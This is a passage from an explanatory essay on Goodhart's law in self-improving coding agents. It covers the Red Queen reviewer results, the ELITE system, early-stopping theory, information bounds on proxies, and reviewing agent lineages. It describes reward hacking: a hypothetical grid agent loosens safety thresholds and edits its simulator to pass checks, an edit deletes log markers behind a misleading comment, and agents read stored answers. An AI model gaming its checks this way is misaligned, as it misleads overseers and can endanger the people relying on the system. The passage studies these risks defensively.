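The Red Queen search with an added code reviewer scored 82.1% on held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering work, compared with 75.0% for the search that used test results alone. There were only 28 tasks, so the difference was 23 tasks against 21. On 166 held-out Polyglot tasks, the lead was smaller, at 71.7% to 69.9%.

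It is also doubtful that the reviewer's verdicts produced the better coder. Every DeepSWE reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so its approval was weak evidence that a patch worked. The final reviewer accepted 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones, but it took over only after the system had written the winning coder. Iacob and colleagues suggest that work on reviewing may have improved coding directly, since 83% of the accepted code changes either altered parts that the coder and reviewer shared or altered both. The gap was only two tasks, so luck could also explain it.

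The results for papers look stronger. A panel of four reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers from the fixed-evaluator search and 40.5% from the best Red Queen writer. Finding that writer took about five times as much search, but with nearly equal amounts of search, the Red Queen rate was still 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search. Without that reviewer, the rates are 25.7% and 43.7%, so the gain does not depend on its judgments.

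However, all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, the same language model as the writers. They also disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another 86%. The writers clearly became better at satisfying reviewers built on this model, but no human expert judged the papers, so we don't know whether the science in them improved.

The anchor is also a proxy. Acceptance decisions reflect the tastes and mistakes of the people who made them, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a biased anchor lets evaluators drift. Even a good anchor cannot reward evaluators for surpassing its standard. The system also reuses the anchor at every checkpoint, so reviewers could overfit it just as agents overfit a hidden test. In the DeepSWE run, the system replaced the reviewer 11 times based on 114 labelled patches.

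### Choosing changes without task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, from November 2026, describes a system called ELITE that never runs its new agents on benchmark tasks during the search. In each of ten generations, a language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. The system applies each improvement to a separate copy of that agent, and scripts reject any version that does not compile, load its tools or stay within the permitted files. The model then compares the remaining versions and writes one new agent that combines the changes it considers useful and compatible. If this agent passes a stricter check of its basic operation, it replaces the current agent.

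In one generation, for example, one version of the agent reported whether a command had failed but timed out on long outputs, while another could read long outputs but did not report failures. The combined agent could read long outputs and reported failures.

The table shows results with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs of each search:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
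|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The Darwin and Huxley machines selected agents using the same 60 Pro tasks reported in the table, which inflates their scores there. ELITE nearly matched them without using those tasks, and it was the only one of the three that clearly improved on the other two benchmarks. It cost about $8 per run, against $45 and $30 for the other two. Their gains may have transferred poorly only because of this set-up, since much of the improvement in their own studies carried over to new tasks.

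A variant of ELITE better isolates the effect of selecting by score. It built seven versions per generation as before, but kept whichever scored highest on 30 Pro tasks. It reached 91.7% on Pro, 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. Compared with ordinary ELITE, it did better on Pro, the benchmark used for selection, and worse on the other two, as Goodhart's law predicts. But this was a single run, and the variant also omitted the step that combines changes.

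ELITE replaces the score mainly with the language model's opinion of what makes a good coding agent. The model is told to keep "the strongest compatible capability improvements", and it has to judge strength by reading code. Its opinion is also a proxy and can mislead. When the model instead compared the seven versions in pairs and kept the overall favourite, the final agent scored 46.0% on Polyglot, well below the starting agent's 64.0%. This result also comes from a single run.

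ELITE puts little optimisation pressure on this proxy. It follows one lineage for ten generations, so it has few chances to find changes that the model favours but that have no other benefit. A search through thousands of proposals would have many more chances, and it might select for persuasive descriptions, since the model reads a summary of each change before choosing which code to inspect in full.

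The validity checks also help select agents. Without them, the final agents were far worse than the starting agent on Verified and Polyglot. The checks measure whether a program works at all, which seems to be enough to prevent collapse, but they cannot detect a loss of skill. In a run the researchers examined afterwards, two of the five accepted updates lowered the Pro score, which a developer relying on ELITE alone would not have noticed.

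### The geometry of stopping early

A developer can also keep the score but stop optimising it before it becomes misleading. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Together, these points form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in which reward rises fastest. The directions for the proxy and the goal are separated by an angle θ.

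Optimisation first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, the goal rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may lead away from the goal.

A simplified two-dimensional case shows the turn. Suppose policies can reach any point where x + 2y ≤ 3 and x and y are both at least 0. The proxy is x + y, and the goal might be either x + 3y or 3x + y, each about 27° from the proxy.

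| Policy | Proxy, x + y | If the goal is x + 3y | If the goal is 3x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path reaches the edge, (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest proxy, (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The rule stops the policy once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. Below that rate, at least one goal within the angle θ would start to fall. The threshold here is 0.63, and the proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance before the turn and 0.45 after it, so the policy stops at (1, 1).

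Stopping there prevents a fall from 4 to 3 if the goal is x + 3y, but prevents a rise from 4 to 9 if the goal is 3x + y. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only the angle.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, so in most cases there was no fall to prevent. With it, the true reward never fell, but the average loss from stopping too soon was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding such a fall is essential.

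The guarantee requires an upper limit on the angle θ, and it fails if the true angle is larger. Developers could estimate the angle if experts could assess the true reward on a sample of behaviour, but developers have no such sample for competence at tasks that nobody has written yet.

The underlying theorem compares any two policies, so in principle developers could apply it to a parent and a child, accepting the child only if its gain in score was large relative to the change in its behaviour. Measuring that change across every situation a coding agent might meet is impractical, but the reasoning suggests that developers should be suspicious of a child that behaves very differently and scores only slightly higher.

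### Weak proxies and capable agents

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. If that point can't be located in advance, a safe limit has to fall well short of it, and developers must accept losses like those in the grid worlds.

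A theoretical argument for limiting capability comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They model an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy for its designer's preferences about outcomes. To keep the true value above a safety threshold v, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about those preferences:

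bits ≥ D(v ‖ u) ÷ p

Here u is slightly above the value from maximising an arbitrary reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities v and u. The last term, p, is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a trillion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 trillion bits.

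This result unrealistically assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous.

A proxy with much less information can still be useful to a weaker optimiser. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on the best uninformed policy, provided that optimisation stays limited. In their model, the same proxy can therefore help an agent of limited capability and lead a sufficiently capable one to disaster. The theorem establishes that a helpful level of optimisation exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find that level.

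In a population of agents, the pressure on the score comes from the number of candidates and rounds as well as from each agent's ability. Developers can track an outside test and stop selecting when scores on it level off, as they did on most of AIDE²'s outside tests while its private grade was still rising. The outside test then becomes part of the selection process, so developers need a different test for the final report.

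### When a second measure helps

One score is easier to satisfy by accident than two. Suppose again that one candidate in 200 has an exploit that earns full marks on the first measure. Whether a second measure helps depends on how many of those exploits also work on it. The table shows the chance that at least one candidate in a search can exploit every measure in use:

| Candidates | One measure | Two measures, unrelated weaknesses | Two measures, a tenth of exploits work on both |
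|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 2% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 22% | 99% |

Adding a second measure makes a search of 1,000 candidates fairly safe if its weaknesses are unrelated to those of the first. But if even a tenth of the exploits work on both measures, a search of 10,000 candidates will almost certainly find one that does.

Measures built on the same language model probably share weaknesses. When Wolf and colleagues required two probes to approve each training task, the tasks stayed almost as narrow as with one probe. But a second probe trained on the first one's mistakes restored the variety. Adding a measure helps when developers know what the existing one misses and build the new one to detect it.

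How developers combine the measures also affects which agent ranks first. Suppose an agent scores 100% on one of two measures through an exploit and 40% on the other, while the best honest agent scores 55% on both. Averaging the scores gives the exploiting agent 70% and ranks it first. Taking the lower score gives it 40% and ranks it behind the honest agent.

XLand's original dominance rule was even stricter, requiring a child to match its parent on every measure. Such a rule blocks real progress when scores are noisy. If a better child has an 80% chance of coming out ahead on each of ten independent measures, it comes out ahead on all ten only 11% of the time.

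No list of measures covers everything. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing safety simulations. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the simulations still pass. Developers could rule out this exploit once they knew about it, but there are too many possible exploits to list beforehand, and a search that runs long enough tends to find one that all the measures miss.

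### Reading an agent's ancestry

People can look for problems that no one thought to measure. Self-modifying systems make this easier because they record what changed at each step. The Red Queen search on DeepSWE produced an archive of 82 agents, but the winning coder's lineage had only five steps, and two of those changed no code. A person could read the other three changes closely.

Such a review could catch an edit that deletes log markers or reads stored answers. It is less likely to catch a shortcut that arises from how the language model responds to a harmless-looking instruction. A comment can also mislead a reviewer, as the one on the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers might have done. Iacob and colleagues read their lineages to explain what the search had found, not to decide which agents to keep, so their work does not show how reliable review would be as a safeguard.

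If reviewers decide which lineages continue, their approval becomes another measure that agents are selected on. Suppose they catch three quarters of exploits, about the rate that Wang, Zhang and Shao measured for a language model auditing planted edits. If the search produces five exploits and reviewers catch each one independently, at least one gets through 76% of the time. If reviewers only discard the agents they catch, the rest of the population can try again. Reviewers can do more by treating each exploit as evidence of a fault in the evaluator, repairing the fault and re-scoring the whole archive.
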